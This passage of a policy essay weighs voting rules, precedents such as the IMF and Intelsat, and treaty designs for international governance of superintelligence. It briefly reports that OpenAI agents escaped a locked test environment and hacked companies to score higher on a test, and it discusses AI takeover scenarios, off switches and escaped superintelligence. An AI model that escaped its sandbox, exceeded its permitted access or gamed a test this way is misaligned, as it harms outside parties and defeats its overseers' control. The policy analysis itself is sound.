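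Faggella wants the body to keep correcting its course, but with these three blocs, a majority would always want to replace the current goal: A with C, then C with B, then B with A. Nobody could plan research around goals that kept changing. A rule requiring more than two-thirds of the votes would stop this cycle, but it would also lock in whichever goal the body adopted first.

Cycles do not always occur. If a large number of voters ranked three options at random, about 9% of votes would produce no option that beats all the others. With five options, the number of examples Faggella gives, the figure is about 25%. Real preferences are often orderly enough to avoid the problem. If the options lie along a single line, such as from strict limits on AI to none, and each state prefers options closer to its favourite, some option will always at least tie with every other. The economist Duncan Black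 showed this in 1948. But the guarantee fails once states decide about AI and enhancement together, because the options no longer lie on one line. This is another reason to let the AI part of the body start by itself.

A cleverer voting rule would not remove the difficulty entirely. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options and at least two voters, no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

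- It works for any rankings the voters may have.
- It gives a consistent group ranking, without cycles.
- If every voter prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's choice between two options depends only on how voters rank those two.
- No single voter always gets their way.

Majority voting in pairs breaks the consistency condition, and points systems break the condition that only the two options being compared should matter. Suppose five states each give two points to their favourite future, one to the next and none to the last. Three states rank the futures A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins. Without C on the list, A would beat B by three states to two. A government that wanted B would therefore have a reason to add C to the list, even though no state ranks C first.

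Arrow's theorem applies to methods that use only rankings. The body could instead ask states to score each future by how strongly they favor or oppose it, but each state would then have a reason to exaggerate.

### Agreeing only on what to exclude

Governments might find it easier to agree on what to avoid. In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly's annual meeting, more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, with robust enforcement. Their suggestions include banning AI control of nuclear weapons, AI that copies itself without human approval, and systems that nobody can shut down. Governments had not reached such an agreement by early December 2026.

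This approach suits states with different values, since a religious government and a secular one can both oppose an AI that nobody can switch off without sharing a view of human dignity. It is also closest to what worked for the UN, because hunger and disease are outcomes that nearly everyone wants to avoid.

But the approach works only for futures that everyone is willing to give up. In the voting example, each option is the worst outcome for one bloc, so if every bloc could rule out its least favorite, none would remain. If the blocs excluded only a fourth option they all hated, such as an uncontrolled race, they would still have to choose among A, B and C. Red lines also need exact definitions. Most governments would agree that AI should not escape human control, but they might disagree about whether a particular system is about to escape it.

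### Agreeing on criteria

States could also agree on how to judge possible futures before judging any particular one. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) propose a method for governments with different values. They start with the weight a government already gives to an aim and ask how the arrival of superintelligence should change it, without judging which values are correct. They call the result a "vector field", after the mathematical term for a map with an arrow at every point, because governments start from different positions but may all have reason to move in a similar direction.

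Governments disagree, for example, about how much the rich owe the poor. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if superintelligence made the world economy 50 to 75 times larger, 5% of its output could pay everyone $40,000 a year. A government that cared only slightly about poverty could then afford to end it. The main task would be to ensure that whoever controlled the wealth cared at least that much.

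They derive twelve criteria in four groups.

| Group | What good policy would provide |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Early benefits; safe AI; a way to stabilise the world if cooperation fails; little turmoil |
| Allocation | A share for everyone exposed to the risk; support for widely accepted values that cost little; no needless upheaval in who holds wealth and power |
| Population | No mistreatment of digital minds that can feel; foresight about how many new beings to create |
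| Process | Wisdom and technical understanding; fast decisions; rules that can adapt |

The requirement that everyone share the benefits is probably the most useful one for a treaty. The argument is that a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would still bear part of the risk, so she should also receive part of the gain. Countries with no AI industry would have an obvious reason to support this requirement.

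The criteria do not settle how to trade one aim against another. If making superintelligence safe takes time, safety conflicts with early benefits. Some people alive today might hope superintelligence will arrive soon enough to extend their lives, and they would accept more risk than people who expect to gain little. Stabilising the world could require intense global surveillance or a single world authority, which many governments would regard as a disaster in itself. Arrow's theorem also applies here. If the body ranks the futures separately by safety, speed and fairness, it can get a cycle just as it can with three blocs, unless it can say how much safety is worth how much speed. Bostrom and colleagues leave concrete proposals to later research. They wrote the criteria for superintelligence, so the criteria offer little help with brain implants.

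### Postponing the choice

The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have suggested that humanity should delay its final choice. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposes that people first make the world safe from extinction and then take as long as they need, perhaps centuries, to work out what kind of future would be best. This is known as the long reflection. It suits Faggella's problem in one respect, because moral views have changed so much over the past few centuries that a permanent choice made now would probably contain serious mistakes.

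However, a delay would in effect impose the cap (A), because somebody would have to stop everyone else from building superintelligence or altering the species during the reflection. The pro-enhancement bloc, which likes the cap least, would have reason to object. The economist Robin Hanson has objected that only a very powerful world government could prevent irreversible change for so long, and that it might never give up its power. The proposal also leaves open who would do the reflecting and whether they could use advanced AI or enhanced minds to help.

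A shorter delay with a clear end would be easier to accept. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 and signed by more than 100,000 people, takes this form. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and once the plan has "strong public buy-in". Requiring public consent is unusual. Governments did not ask for it before they built nuclear weapons, and AI companies have not asked for it either. But the statement does not specify which public has to consent, how large a majority counts as strong, or who would measure it.

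### What people say they want

Several organisations have surveyed the public about these technologies. The Future of Life Institute ran a survey shortly before it published the statement. The polling firm YouGov asked people in Britain about superintelligence for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on it. The Sentience Institute, an American research group, has asked similar questions in the United States. The Pew Research Center, which takes no position on policy, has studied attitudes to human enhancement.

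| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Whether and when to develop superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% favoured fast, unregulated development |
| YouGov, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Whether to ban the development of "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% in favour |
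| Sentience Institute, 2023 | US adults (3,500 responses across 2021 and 2023) | Whether to ban AI smarter than humans, and AI that can feel | 63% and 69% in favour |
| Pew, November 2021 | 10,260 US adults | Whether widespread brain chips for much faster and more accurate thinking would be good for society | 13% good, 56% bad, 31% unsure |
| Pew, 2019–2020 | Adults in 20 countries and territories | Whether editing a baby's genes to raise intelligence is appropriate | Median of 14% said yes |

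Americans seem wary of both technologies, which would put them closest to the cautious bloc. The result on AI that can feel is especially awkward for Faggella, because he considers a blissful, conscious superintelligence one of the most promising futures.

The Future of Life Institute's 64%, however, combines people who want proof of safety with people who never want superhuman AI, and only the second group would still object once safety was proven. Of the three organisations behind the AI surveys, two campaign for limits on AI, which may have influenced the wording. In Pew's 2021 survey, 59% said that brain chips would be more acceptable if people could switch the effects on and off, and large majorities supported chips that would help paralysed people move. So opposition to enhancement depends on a device's design as well as its purpose.

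Opinion also varies between countries. In Pew's international survey, 64% of Indians thought it appropriate to edit a baby's genes for intelligence, compared with the survey median of 14%. Pew did not poll mainland China, and the AI surveys cover only the United States and Britain. None of the surveys had respondents rank the options, so the results cannot show whether real publics' preferences would form a cycle.

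Consent might also become less meaningful as AI improves. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. If a company could use such a system to win support for superintelligence, a favourable poll would show only that the system was persuasive. They suggest that consent might count only if people had a qualified AI adviser of their own. Measuring consent before such systems exist would be a simpler safeguard, but people would then be judging a technology they had never seen.

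### Asking citizens

A citizens' assembly selects members of the public by lottery and gives them time and expert advice before asking for recommendations, whereas surveys record what people think before they have studied a subject. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, proposes such assemblies for AI in its *Submission to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CFG wants them to meet alongside the Global Dialogue, a UN forum open to all member states, and wants the UN to publish their conclusions next to the submissions from governments. It also suggests using online tools between sessions to find points on which people in different countries already agree. These tools would be an inexpensive way to gather scenarios for Faggella's map.

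A global assembly is possible, at least on a small scale. In 2021, organisers used population data and a lottery to choose 100 people from around the world to discuss climate change. They met mostly online, for 68 hours over eleven weeks. They presented a declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow, but governments had no duty to act on it.

An assembly of 100 people chosen in proportion to world population would have about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese and four Americans. That is fair to individuals, but the American government would be unlikely to let such a group decide the future of its AI industry. A random sample of 100 also has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so a narrow majority in the assembly would be weak evidence of what the world thinks. Future generations, who would live with the decision longest, cannot be selected by lottery, so CFG proposes a permanent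 rapporteur to speak for them.

An assembly, like any other group, can produce a voting cycle, but discussion may make one less likely. Christian List and colleagues compared people's rankings before and after organised deliberation and reported in 2013 that participants came closer to arranging the options along a single line, the condition under which Black's result holds. People can meet this condition while disagreeing about which option is best, as long as they agree on what the disagreement is about.

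CFG cites as a precedent Ireland, where a convention of 66 randomly chosen citizens, 33 politicians and a chair recommended legalizing same-sex marriage, and voters approved it in a 2015 referendum. There is no global equivalent of the referendum that gave this recommendation its force, so a world assembly would have to hand its conclusions to governments, which could ignore them.

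## Who would sit and who would decide

Someone must have the authority to adopt the shared goals. In the goals essay on Emerj, Faggella forecasts how the bargaining would go. He divides countries and companies into the "tech powerful", which are likely to build and profit from strong AI and neurotechnology, and the "less powerful", which have little chance of doing so.

| Issue | Tech powerful | Less powerful |
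|---|---|---|
| Whether to have a body | Mostly against | For |
| Membership | Permanent seats for themselves | No permanent members who dominate |
| Pace of development | Faster | Slower, so that they can keep up |
| Location of research | At home, where it is most effective | Partly in their own countries, as a matter of fairness |

The forecast about pace is the least certain. A poor country that expected cheap medicines from advanced AI might want it sooner, especially if a treaty guaranteed the country a share. Some countries, such as Japan and the Netherlands, fit neither group. They do not lead in AI, but they make equipment that chip factories need and have restricted its export, so they could bargain for more than an equal vote.

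Powerful states do join groups that they can shape, so the forecast that they will resist governance needs a qualification. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries, including the United States, had joined all of them. Another 118 had joined none, including 48 of Africa's 54 countries.

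### Four ways to decide

The main question for each state is whether it can block a decision it dislikes.

| Rule | Example | Who can block a decision alone | Who can be outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | UN General Assembly | Nobody | Every state |
| Permanent vetoes | UN Security Council | Each of the five permanent members | The ten elected members |
| Votes weighted by contribution | International Monetary Fund (IMF) | The United States, on major decisions only | Every state on ordinary decisions; all but the United States on major ones |
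| Expert advice | The UN's scientific panel on AI | No state, but any state can ignore the advice | States do not vote |

The United States and China each have one of the 193 votes in the General Assembly, where a citizen of Iceland counts for almost 900 times as much as an American. Both governments can accept this because Assembly resolutions rarely bind anyone. Losing the 2025 vote on the development goals, for example, did not force the United States to change any policy. If the Assembly could order an American company to stop training an AI model, the United States would probably leave.

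The Security Council can bind states, but China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto its decisions. A resolution needs nine of 15 votes, so seven elected members acting together can also block one. Similar vetoes in a global committee would help keep both leading states in it, but would prevent it from acting against either one. They would stop the voting cycle described earlier only by keeping whichever goal was adopted first in place.

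Each extra veto makes agreement harder. If every veto holder independently supported 80% of proposals, 64% would pass with two veto holders but only 33% with five. Permanent seats are also hard to remove. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council owe their seats to the Second World War, and each can block an amendment to the UN Charter. A list of AI powers drawn up in 2026 could be just as outdated by 2060.

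### How the IMF's voting works

The IMF, which lends to countries in financial crisis, gives its 191 members votes largely in proportion to their financial contributions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025), the United States has 16.49% of the votes, and major decisions need 85%. Any member with more than 15% can therefore veto these decisions, and only the United States has that much.

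Other members can block a major decision only by voting together. Japan (6.14%), China (6.08%) and Germany (5.31%) have enough votes to do so, with a combined 17.53%, but Brazil, Russia, India and China do not, with 13.52%. Most day-to-day decisions, such as approving a loan, need only 50%, so the other members can outvote the United States on them.

A high voting threshold gives members more power to block proposals but less power to pass them. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, measures influence with the Banzhaf index, which counts the winning coalitions that would lose if a given member left and expresses that count as a share of all members' counts. At a 50% threshold, the American index is 23.26%, well above its share of the votes. At 85%, it falls to 2.91%, the same as for Japan, China and Germany, because a coalition that reaches 85%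 would rarely still win without any one of them. The index unrealistically treats every coalition as equally likely, and it does not show that only the United States can block a proposal alone. Even so, a leading state that insists on a high threshold should expect trouble passing its own proposals.

A threshold of about 58% would bring each member's influence closest to its share of the votes. But only 26% of possible coalitions could then pass a decision, compared with about half at a 50% threshold.

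A state can also veto a decision unintentionally. In 2023, the IMF's governors approved an increase in members' contributions that cannot take effect without US consent. Both the Biden and Trump administrations asked Congress to authorise it. IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'* reported that the Treasury was still seeking approval in October 2026. Devex's *3 things to know about IMF quota reform* reported that an earlier reform waited more than five years for Congress. A similar delay could make a rule on AI obsolete before it took effect.

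Weighted votes also go out of date. China's share of the world economy rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, far above its share of IMF votes. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) says this gap is widely thought to have helped motivate China to create the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has 26.4% of the votes. The bank's most important decisions need 75%, so China can veto them. If an AI body gave a leading state too few votes, that state might start a rival body with its own rules.

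Poor countries do much worse. Ethiopia and 16 other African states together have 1.40% of IMF votes, according to Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*. Founders could protect such countries by also requiring approval from a majority of states. The IMF has a similar rule for changes to its charter, which need three-fifths of the members as well as 85% of the votes.

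The founders would also have to decide how to allocate votes. Financial contributions are easy to count, but basing votes on them would let rich states buy influence. Compute would match capability more closely, but states would then gain votes by building data centres, which would encourage the race the voting rule was meant to restrain.

### How the United States gave up control of Intelsat

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, began with one dominant member and later moved to shared control. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded it in 1964 to own and run a global satellite network. The research organisation Forethought studies how to prepare for advanced AI, and its paper *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends Intelsat as a model for an international AI project.

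Votes depended on expected use of the network, and the United States began with about 61%. Later members could receive at most 17% between them, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion to make room. The American share could therefore fall only to about 61 × 0.83 = 50.6%, still a majority. (Forethought puts the starting share at 60.1%, but that would have shrunk to 49.9%, below the guaranteed minimum of 50.5% that it also reports.)

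The United States could not decide everything alone. The founding treaty, published in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), listed fourteen matters on which the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5 percentage points. The United States had 61% of the votes, so these decisions needed 73.5%. The other members had 39% in total and could not act without the United States, which in turn needed some European support because Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them.

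If members could not agree on certain budgets, contracts or launches within 60 days, the required margin fell to 8.5 points, which those three countries could only just supply. Europe could therefore delay such a decision but not block it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

Under the treaty, Intelsat would also try to spread contracts among members roughly in proportion to their shares when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery time. A similar rule could help settle the dispute Faggella expects over where research is done, though it would offer little to countries with no competitive laboratory.

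Intelsat's other members accepted American control at the start in return for a promise of new negotiations. Its committee had to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the United States then had to call a conference within three months. The new agreement took effect in February 1973. It capped the American share at 40%, regardless of how much the United States used the network, and created an assembly in which each country had one vote. Other parts of the organisation kept weighted voting.

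The United States could have refused the new terms. According to the UN Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization*, they needed the support of two-thirds of the member states that together held at least two-thirds of the shares, and the United States still held more than half. But it had wanted a cooperative network to win influence in developing countries during the Cold War, and the network needed ground stations abroad. A state that leads in AI may also need its allies, particularly those that make chips and chip-making equipment.

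Intelsat is weaker evidence about cooperation between rivals. The Soviet Union stayed out of it and launched a competing system in 1971, whereas a body for superintelligence would need China as a member from the start.

### Designs for AI

Early proposals for AI focused on what international institutions should do and said less about how states would vote. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four possible institutions. The political scientist Robert Trager and employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI helped write it.

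- A Commission on Frontier AI would seek scientific agreement on risks and opportunities, as the UN's climate panel does for climate change.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards and possibly monitor compliance.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would give poorer countries access to advanced systems.
- An AI Safety Project would bring researchers together to make AI safer.

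The second comes closest to Faggella's transparency committee. None of them would choose between futures for humanity, so his steering committee has no counterpart among them. Ho and colleagues made their proposal when international work on AI consisted mostly of principles and declarations, and they left open whether governments should create new institutions or adapt old ones.

Later that year, a larger group considered the question. The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* says 335 people from 65 countries assessed 40 possible rules and five governance models. But the full results, in the Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), show that 338 people signed in, only 229 answered any question, and between 179 and 190 rated each model.

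The study was a real-time Delphi, an online survey in which participants can read each other's comments and change their answers until the deadline. It ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023. The table gives effectiveness ratings calculated from the published counts.

| Model | High or very high | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies and others, assisted by narrow AI systems | 50% | 20% |
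| A UN agency for AGI, with some tasks left to existing agencies | 46% | 24% |
| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 45% | 25% |
| The most powerful chips in a few centres under international supervision | 42% | 36% |
| A UN agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41% | 26% |

No model had the confidence of more than about half the respondents, and the differences between the models are small. Even a random sample of 180 people would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and this sample was not random, because the Millennium Project recruited people through its own branches and contacts. About 39% came from Europe and 3% from Africa, and 76% of those who gave their gender were men. The participants included Faggella himself and two members of the Project, Jerome Glenn and Ted Gordon. The ratings show what interested people thought, but they are poor evidence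 of what governments or the public would accept.

Some individual rules were more popular. 75% of participants gave nine or ten out of ten to a rule that an AGI must not be able to disable a human-controlled off switch. Only 28% gave such a score to learning from the inspection systems of the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties. The survey had no question about how votes should work, but one participant's comment proposed majority rule without vetoes and a time limit on every rule.

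### Seats for companies

Governments would hold the seats in a traditional treaty body, but a few companies build the most advanced AI and employ many of the people who understand it. Faggella expects powerful companies to resist governance at first. If they come to see it as inevitable, some may support it early to gain an advantage over competitors, for example by backing safety rules that smaller companies cannot afford to follow.

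Intelsat gave companies a direct role by letting each government sign the operating agreement itself or choose a public or private company to sign it. The United States chose COMSAT, a private corporation created by Congress. Telecommunications carriers owned half its shares and the general public the other half, and the US president appointed three of its 15 directors. COMSAT had a conflict of interest because it both cast the American votes and managed the satellites. The treaty limited the problem by making COMSAT's pay as manager one of the 14 matters that needed support from other members.

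The 1973 agreement gave governments and telecommunications organisations separate roles, according to a US Senate report. An AI body could do the same, with governments deciding the rules and companies advising on how to apply them. But the United States has several competing AI companies. If one represented the whole country, it might learn its rivals' secrets or help write rules that hurt them.

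The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, goes further and gives companies votes. Each country sends two delegates from its government, one from employers and one from workers, and all four vote independently. An AI committee built this way might give one vote to developers and another to people affected by AI. This would stop governments from speaking for everyone, but it would also let the companies vote on their own inspections.

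Giving companies an advisory role seems safer than giving them a vote. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI suggested that governments lead one part of each international meeting on AI and hear from companies and civil society in another. Companies could also have a legal duty to give inspectors information but no vote on the findings. The inspectors would still depend on the companies to explain their systems, and some inspectors might hope to work for the companies later.

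### Could the body become a world government?

The most serious objection is that a body able to direct all advanced intelligence might end up ruling everyone. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how this could happen to the first project that builds AGI, even if nobody intended it:

1. The project has to decide whose instructions its AGI will follow, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board.
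2. The AGI helps to design better AI, which leads quickly to superintelligence.
3. The project becomes so far ahead that it can disarm other states, stop them from building their own superintelligence and take over most economic activity.
4. Whoever controls the board therefore controls the world.

The argument assumes that the AI stays obedient and that progress is fast, sustained and concentrated in one project. If rivals catch up or progress slows, the danger is much smaller. Forethought presents the note as unfinished and holds its policy conclusions only weakly.

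The objection applies most strongly to a body that builds superintelligence itself. It applies less to inspectors who only check data centres, because they would not command a superintelligence. Faggella's proposal falls between the two, because his steering committee would direct research by others. If the committee could also decide who may build superintelligence and whose instructions the system obeys, it would have much of the same power as a body that built the system itself.

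International membership has mixed effects. A company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government can watch it and take control. A group of governments has more military power and may include the whole chip supply chain, so outsiders have fewer ways to restrain it. Forethought still prefers a project run by several governments to one run by a single government, because the other governments could resist if one became authoritarian.

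Forethought also prefers a coalition of democracies to a global democracy, partly because it doubts that the United States would give up enough power for a global one. It argues that the step from one ruler to 100 million represented people is far greater than the further step to eight billion. That is true as a ratio, but it would not reassure the billions of people left out. The coalition would also exclude China. Forethought recognises that excluded countries might steal the AI, neglect safety to catch up or attack the project, and recommends offering them major benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. But a promise from a future superpower is hard to enforce, and this arrangement could provoke the conflict that Faggella wants to avoid.

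Each country in the coalition would have a fixed, weighted share of the votes. If votes followed population, a country could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. Fixed shares remove that incentive but go out of date, as China's experience at the IMF shows.

### Limits on the body's power

Members could limit the body's mandate to inspecting AI projects and forbidding dangerous ones, and bar it from ever owning or operating superintelligence. This would remove the most direct route to tyranny. But the body could still abuse its power to forbid projects, for instance by approving one country's and rejecting another's. Somebody would also have to interpret the mandate. In 2025, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the IMF of exceeding its mandate. GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions* reports that the IMF then scaled back its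 work on climate and gender under American pressure. A powerful member can therefore use a dispute about the mandate to increase its influence.

Another safeguard is an expiry date. Forethought recommends a temporary arrangement that members must renegotiate after some years, with Intelsat as the precedent. But the Intelsat treaty set only a deadline for talks. It would have stayed in force if they had failed, and its replacement took effect three years after the target date. A treaty that did expire would put more pressure on a dominant member, but if talks failed, inspections would end too. Neither kind of clause helps much if superintelligence arrives before the deadline. Its controllers might refuse to renegotiate because they could overpower the other members, which the United States could not have done to its allies with communications satellites.

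The founders could also divide powers between separate organisations, so that one chose the goals, another inspected AI projects and a third judged violations. If each had a 10% chance of falling under a single state's control, and the risks were independent, the chance that all three would do so would be 0.1%. If one state paid for and staffed all three, that chance could be close to 10%. The same problem would arise if all three relied on one company's AI for advice.

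Governments can also influence staff in ways that formal rules do not cover. According to GZERO Media, the IMF gave its second-highest post to Bessent's former chief of staff and reportedly dropped a candidate for chief economist who had criticised American tariffs. The evidence of capture is mixed, since an American has traditionally held the second-highest post and the chief economist job went to another critic of the tariffs. According to the Congressional Research Service, China has reportedly pressured World Bank officials to improve its rating in an important publication. Long, non-renewable terms for inspectors and automatic publication of their findings would make such pressure harder to apply, though a government could still threaten to withdraw its funding.

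These limits would not stop a company or state outside the body from building superintelligence and seizing power. They also would not restrain a superintelligence that had escaped human control, because it would not need the body's approval to act.

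## How research would be steered toward the goals

The UN's development goals did little to redirect funding, and goals for AI and enhancement would do no better unless the body could change what laboratories work on. It could fund research directly, own part of the companies that do it, fund some technologies ahead of others, or limit the pace of the most advanced work.

### Joint projects

Governments sometimes pool money for research that is too expensive for one country. Two well-known examples are CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France.

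| | CERN | ITER |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 1954 | 2007 |
| Members | 25 states by 2025, nearly all European | China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States |
| Contributions | About 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year in cash, roughly in proportion to national income | About 45% from the EU and 9% from each of the others, mostly as finished parts |
| Delay | First collisions in the Large Hadron Collider slipped from 2005 to 2009 | First operation slipped from 2016 to 2034 |
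| What members share | Published results | All intellectual property from the project |

ITER's members contribute parts for the reactor because each wanted its own industry to learn how to make them. The parts come from different continents and have to fit together, but sections of the reactor's steel chamber arrived with edges too uneven to weld as planned. In 2006, the partners expected construction to cost about €5 billion. That estimate had already multiplied by the time they presented a new schedule in 2024, which added about €5 billion more.

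Even so, ITER is the more encouraging precedent for a body that needs both leading states. China, Russia and the United States have all stayed in it despite sanctions and the war in Ukraine, whereas CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024. The partners can share everything because fusion offers no quick military advantage. An AI project would have to guard its main product, the trained model, because anyone who copied it could run it. The project also could not survive an 18-year delay.

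William MacAskill tries to avoid these problems in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI and later superintelligence, and its members would ban frontier training (the training of the most advanced models) everywhere else. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later. Countries that stayed outside but stopped frontier training would receive cheap access to the AI, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. The rest would lose all trade in AI.

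The United States would hold 52% of the shares, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%. Other investors could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries could vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as which values the AI follows and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. The consent requirement is more important than the two-thirds vote. If companies bought the whole 23%, at most 77 of every 100 shares would carry votes, and the United States would have at least 67.5% of those votes. Unless the treaty fixed its voting share at 52%, only the other founders could then block a major decision it supported.

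MacAskill adds physical safeguards in case the United States tried to take over. Half of the data centres would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and six would have to agree to unlock it.

The project would favour helpful capabilities over dangerous ones, but it would also fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. MacAskill is willing to have AGI arrive sooner as a result, because a large lead would let the project stop and start development as it chose. On current trends, he expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, several hundred times CERN's annual budget.

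He favours the plan only tentatively and expects many of its details to be wrong. His main worries are that nobody has governed a technology this way before, that a bureaucracy might make worse decisions than well-regulated companies, and that the project would concentrate power. More participants would also make theft harder to prevent. The plan may also fall short of Faggella's purpose, because it does not need China to join and so might steer only the research of America and its allies.

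### Shared ownership

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes to spread control through the stock market instead. People, companies and governments anywhere could buy shares in the company or companies developing AGI, up to a limit of perhaps 20% for any one country. The host government would set safety rules and promise not to seize the company or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom thinks the present situation roughly resembles this model. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, moved closer to it by selling shares to the public in November 2026.

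Bostrom argues that open ownership would be fairer than a national project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. He puts the coefficient for global share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. If the United States nationalised AGI and gave every American an equal stake, the coefficient would be about 0.96, because 95.8% of the world's people would have no stake.

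But a company can distribute its profits widely while a few shareholders keep control. Bostrom illustrates this with three classes of share, which carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If a company issued 900 one-vote shares, 90 ten-vote shares and 10 thousand-vote shares, the holders of the thousand-vote shares would receive 1% of the profits and cast 85% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer to distribute both profits and control widely, though he also suggests reserving the most powerful shares for founders and other key parties.

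Foreign shareholdings could weaken the motive to race. In the RAND model described earlier, with a prize of 10 for the winner and 2 for the loser, mutual restraint becomes stable once the shared damage from racing exceeds 2. If each country owned a fifth of the other's programme, the winner would get 8.4 and the loser 3.6, and restraint would become stable once the damage exceeded 1.2. This works only for gains that a company can pay out as dividends, so it would not reassure a government that feared its rival's army.

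Ownership is also a weak way to steer research. Most investors want profit, so the body's goals would influence a company only through shares held by sympathetic governments and charities, or through the host government's rules. Bostrom leaves those rules mostly to governments.

### Protective technology first

Bostrom has also argued since 2002 for "differential technological development", which means speeding up technologies that protect people and slowing down those that endanger them. The order in which technologies arrive can matter more than the dates. If a dangerous technology were five years away and the defence against it eight, the world would be exposed for three years. Funding that brought the defence forward by two years and a rule that delayed the dangerous technology by one would close the gap without a permanent ban.

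An AI that finds flaws in software is a good candidate for steering because it can help either attackers or defenders. The body could pay hospitals and power companies to scan their systems with it, and ask the developer to delay general release until they have fixed the flaws it finds. The delay might have to be long, because Anthropic alone found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

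For enhancement, the body could fund research into safe ways to remove or switch off a brain implant, and have clinics wait for the results before offering one to healthy customers. Few companies would pay for this research, since being removable does little to help an implant sell. The delay would fit the label "unsafe for now", which Faggella gives to some enhancements in the goals essay on Emerj, if the body stated in advance what would end it, such as ten years of good results in patients. Without such a condition, the delay could easily become permanent.

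Steering research toward the goals requires public money and some ability to predict what a discovery will lead to. Prediction is the harder part. For example, better control of an implant might make it safer for a patient but also make it easier for someone else to manipulate that patient.

### Limits on pace

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested that AI developers could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year, with the backing of a new international organisation. They did not propose a figure for the limit. They also suggested that major governments could set up a project for existing developers to join. They wanted to exempt models well below the frontier from such rules.

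The idea gained support in July 2026. That month, OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week later, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and other companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

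In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for companies in democracies to agree on limits to unchecked progress and for their governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones. President Trump objected that a slowdown would let China catch up, and the Chinese foreign ministry accused the companies of fearmongering, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

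On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a US law with five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block training, internal use or release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
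- Companies would wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

The waiting period is a form of differential development, because companies could still use the new model for safety research, as Diario TI notes. Amodei rejects a full pause and would let a qualified agency set the capability levels.

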